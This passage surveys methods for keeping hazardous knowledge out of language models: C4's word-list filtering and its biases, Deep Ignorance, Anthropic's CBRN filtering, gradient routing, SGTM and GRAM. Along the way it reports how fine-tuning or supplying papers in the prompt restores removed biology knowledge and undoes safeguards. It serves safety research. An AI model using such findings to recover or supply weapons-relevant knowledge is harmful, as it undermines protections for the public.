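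The random assignment also makes the task unusually hard for methods that look for a layer or module, because the facts are scattered across nearly every layer and module. Facts learned in normal training may follow more of a pattern, or may be so spread out that they have no precise location. Boglioni and colleagues accept that finding the right weights after training may not always be realistic. For sensitive data, they suggest confining what a model memorises to chosen weights during training.

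## Keeping a topic out during pretraining: Deep Ignorance and gradient masking

Unlearning requires finding the right weights after training, which is difficult, so some developers try to keep a subject out of the model from the start. The simplest way is to delete documents about it from the pretraining data. An early attempt to clean up training data with a word list showed that such a list can also remove a lot of text it wasn't meant to.

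### The word list behind C4

In 2019, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google built a collection of English web pages called C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and explained how they cleaned it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. To remove offensive text, they dropped every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". To remove computer code, they dropped every page containing a curly bracket.

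*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version made without the word list. The list, which included "sex", originally kept rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Filtering with the list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining pages about 430, presumably because longer pages have more chances to contain a listed word.

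Only 31% of the removed pages in a large sample were mainly sexual. Others concerned science, medicine, law or politics. Of the removed pages mentioning "gay" that the researchers read, 36% were neither offensive nor sexual. The list also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. These rates are approximate because a program trained on tweets identified the dialects, but the gap is too large to dismiss.

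Dodge and colleagues advise against filtering web text with word lists. They expect models trained on the remaining pages to perform poorly on text by and about the groups whose pages were removed. This poor performance is harder to notice than ChatGPT's error message for "David Mayer", because a user can't see which pages were left out of a model's training data.

### Deep Ignorance

A word list can do less damage if it only selects documents for closer review. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind for open models. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from 24,453 biology documents in WMDP's forget text. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a classifier, which checks them for hazardous biology. Searching for words takes little computation, so the whole process used less than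 1% of the amount needed for training.

The list flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% of those in the midtraining data. The experiments relied on the list more than this design suggests. For both filtered models, every flagged document was removed from the main pretraining data without a check by the classifier. In midtraining, one model's data again excluded every flagged document. The other's excluded only those the classifier also rejected, which were 4.96% of all midtraining documents, so nearly half of the flagged documents were kept. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately filtered too much rather than too little.

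Deep Ignorance trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, enough for the unfiltered model to reach about 50% on WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the paper added two stricter tests. One left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other made the model rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. On this second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

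The filtered models showed no overall loss in common-sense reasoning, reading or subjects outside biology. But the tests of harmless knowledge left out virology because it overlaps so much with WMDP. This omission is important because RMU did some of its worst damage in virology.

The strongest evidence that filtering kept the topic out came from retraining the models. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the biology text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had undone earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

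These attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the computing cost would deter few people. O'Brien and colleagues argue that good training text is harder to obtain, particularly on subjects more dangerous than those in WMDP. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much text or expertise an attacker would need.

### What a filtered model can still do

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods work better together. However, no combination withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

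This limits what filtering can do for a chatbot that searches the web. The harm may be small when a user could find and read the same page without the chatbot. A company could even use the limitation to give trusted scientists a model connected to a database of sensitive research, and everyone else the same model without the database.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Other researchers found that removing toxic text from pretraining sometimes made models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. By the same reasoning, deleting every mention of goblins from the pretraining data would not stop a model rewarded for whimsy from mentioning another creature more often.

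Deep Ignorance also tested adding false information about biology to the midtraining data. This was no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic tested filtering on a wider range of subjects and found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models from scratch on the rest. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because guessing alone would score 25%:

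$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 1 - \frac{5.8}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

The unfiltered model was only 8.7 points above chance, so the experiment gives little evidence about models that know the subject well. The filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge, code, prose or harmless chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

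Chen and colleagues' comparison of six classifiers shows that a classifier's test score can be misleading. On machine-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96 out of 1, and a much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so they combined it with the small model in a two-step filter. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained without any filter. The small model alone worked best. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

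### Why filtering documents is coarse

A document filter has to keep or delete the whole document. A medical review might spend one paragraph on how a virus becomes more infectious and twenty on treating patients. Deleting the review loses the information about treatment, and keeping it teaches the model about infectiousness. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) explores filtering individual tokens instead.

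Classifiers also make mistakes. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report that the Deep Ignorance classifier has a precision of 44% at a recall of 98%. At those rates, the filter catches 98 of every 100 hazardous documents but also deletes about 125 harmless ones. A less aggressive filter would miss more hazardous documents, and larger models may need only a few of those to learn something dangerous.

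The developer also has to decide before training what to filter. If the filter turns out to be too broad or too narrow, correcting the mistake means training again. A company that wants one model for vaccine researchers and another for the public would have to pay for two pretraining runs.

### Gradient routing

Another approach is to train on all the documents but control which weights learn from which text. The gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would improve the model's prediction. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block parts of the gradient depending on the text. A simple version of the idea is

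$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, m(x) \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x)$ is the gradient for text $x$, and $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. The mask $m(x)$ contains one number per weight, and $\odot$ multiplies each part of the gradient by the matching number. A 1 lets the weight change, and a 0 keeps it fixed.

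To remove a subject, the developer adds extra units to the model and, during training, directs what the model learns from text on that subject into those units. The developer then deletes the units and trains the model a little more on other text, which repairs some of the damage from the deletion.

Routing a single word can also capture related words. Cloud and colleagues trained a small model while directing what it learned from the token "California" into one number in its activations. After training, tokens such as "Oregon", "Sacramento" and "Texas" were also closely associated with that number, although the researchers had routed only "California". They call this absorption. It could help when a classifier misses some of the text on a subject.

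Gradient routing was tested on children's stories, with the aim of removing a model's knowledge of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands. When some of those stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did. When every story was correctly labelled, filtering was the method most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories.

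In a test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "vaccine" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen units initially damaged predictions of ordinary web text more than predictions of virology text. The researchers then briefly repaired the model and retrained it on two virology documents. Afterward, the prediction loss (the average of $-\log p$) was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on virology text, but only 0.032 higher on web text. Most of the virology increase remained when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the loss, so the method had affected more than those words. However, retraining on two documents is a very mild test of whether the model can relearn the topic.

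### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues developed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a version that causes less damage. They reserve a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject. In their main experiment, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units. They then train the model differently on three kinds of text.

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
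|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Active, and change | Active, but do not change |
| Labelled as another subject | Off | Active, and change |
| Unlabelled | Active, and change | Active, and change |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Training on text labelled as another subject has already adjusted the remaining weights to work without the reserved ones, so removing those does less harm.

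Training on unlabelled text about the unwanted subject can change any weight, so the part of the model that the developer keeps could also learn the subject. Absorption should reduce this. Suppose the reserved weights have learned from labelled articles to predict the word "ribosome" with a probability of 0.9. When the word appears in an unlabelled article, the gradient on its logit has a magnitude of only 0.1, compared with nearly 1 if the model had never learned the word, so the other weights learn little from it.

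Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for this in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabeled Spanish text mainly changed the reserved weights. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the size of the changes cannot fully explain the result, and their direction may matter too.

To measure how much Spanish reached the other weights, they calculated

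$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the reserved weights were removed, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from every document the filter misses. This was a fairly easy test, though, because Spanish and English share far fewer words than hazardous and harmless biology do.

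### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

In a harder test, Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia articles and a model with 254 million weights. They tried to remove biology, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which deleted only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

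The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to match each method's result. For example, 95% in the biology column means that the treated model was as good at biology as an ordinary model is after 5% of its training. A developer wants a high number for biology and low numbers in the other columns.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
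| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative numbers for general knowledge because the filtered models trained on more text about other subjects in place of the removed biology. SGTM removed the most biology and preserved more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. But if 95% is enough for a developer, the weak filter is the better choice, because it did far less damage to related subjects. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that these results make filtering look practical, but they argue that it could work less well for large models, which can learn from the few documents a filter misses.

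Shilov and colleagues tested how quickly the models relearned biology by fine-tuning them on a mixture of biology and other text until they were as good at biology as an unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU needed 50 steps, the weakly filtered model 325, and the SGTM and strictly filtered models 350 each. The SGTM model started with slightly lower general ability, which could have slowed its relearning. After correcting for this, the researchers found that it took about as long as the weakly filtered model. It also relearned faster than the weakly filtered model at first, so SGTM may have removed some of the biology only superficially.

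In principle, one SGTM training run produces two models, a full one for trusted users and a safe one without the reserved weights. But with the standard settings, even the full model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. Looser masking raised this figure to 70%, but it also raised the safe model's from 1% to 12%.

All these models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. They are much stronger evidence that the method can work than that it would remove weapons knowledge from a large model.

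### Larger trials in 2026

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a related method, GRAM, on models with up to 5 billion weights. Alex Cloud and Cem Anil worked on both this paper and SGTM, so this was not an independent replication.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. In the main experiment, the subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module and sometimes trains the shared weights as well. The developer can later switch any combination of modules on or off. The post *modular pretraining enables access control* gives the example of a vetted biosecurity lab that gets a model with advanced virology knowledge, while other users get the same model without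 it.

With complete labels, a GRAM model with 800 million weights had about the same knowledge as separate models trained on filtered data. Filtering took five training runs to produce five combinations of subjects, while GRAM took one. A simpler method, training a model without the sensitive text and then teaching each subject to a small set of added weights, did about as well. But that model got worse when several sets were active at once, while GRAM's modules worked well together.

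GRAM's main advantage appeared when half the training data had no labels. On the subjects meant to be kept out, the filtered models performed as well as an ordinary model that had completed 85% of its training, while GRAM performed as well as one that had completed 60%. A model can predict much of any scientific paper from its general knowledge of English, which helps explain why GRAM's figure still seems high.

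The gap between filtered and ordinary models on removed subjects widened as models grew, and GRAM followed the same trend. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion weights and above. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model gave an unexpected result on virology, which they attribute to the model's settings. Their relearning test used about 0.5 million tokens, compared with 305 million in Deep Ignorance, so it is much weaker evidence of resistance to a determined attacker. They measured only how well models predicted text, and did not test whether instruction training would weaken the separation between subjects.

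Switching off a module is enough when a company keeps the weights private. If it publishes the weights, it has to delete the module first, because anyone with the complete weights could switch it back on.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes its gradient routing experiments as the largest so far, with models of 8 billion weights in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. The experiments directed new learning into small sets of weights attached to a finished model and kept the model's original weights fixed. This method requires no new pretraining and could help confine an unwanted behavior learned from a reward. It cannot remove dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining, because that knowledge remains in the original weights.
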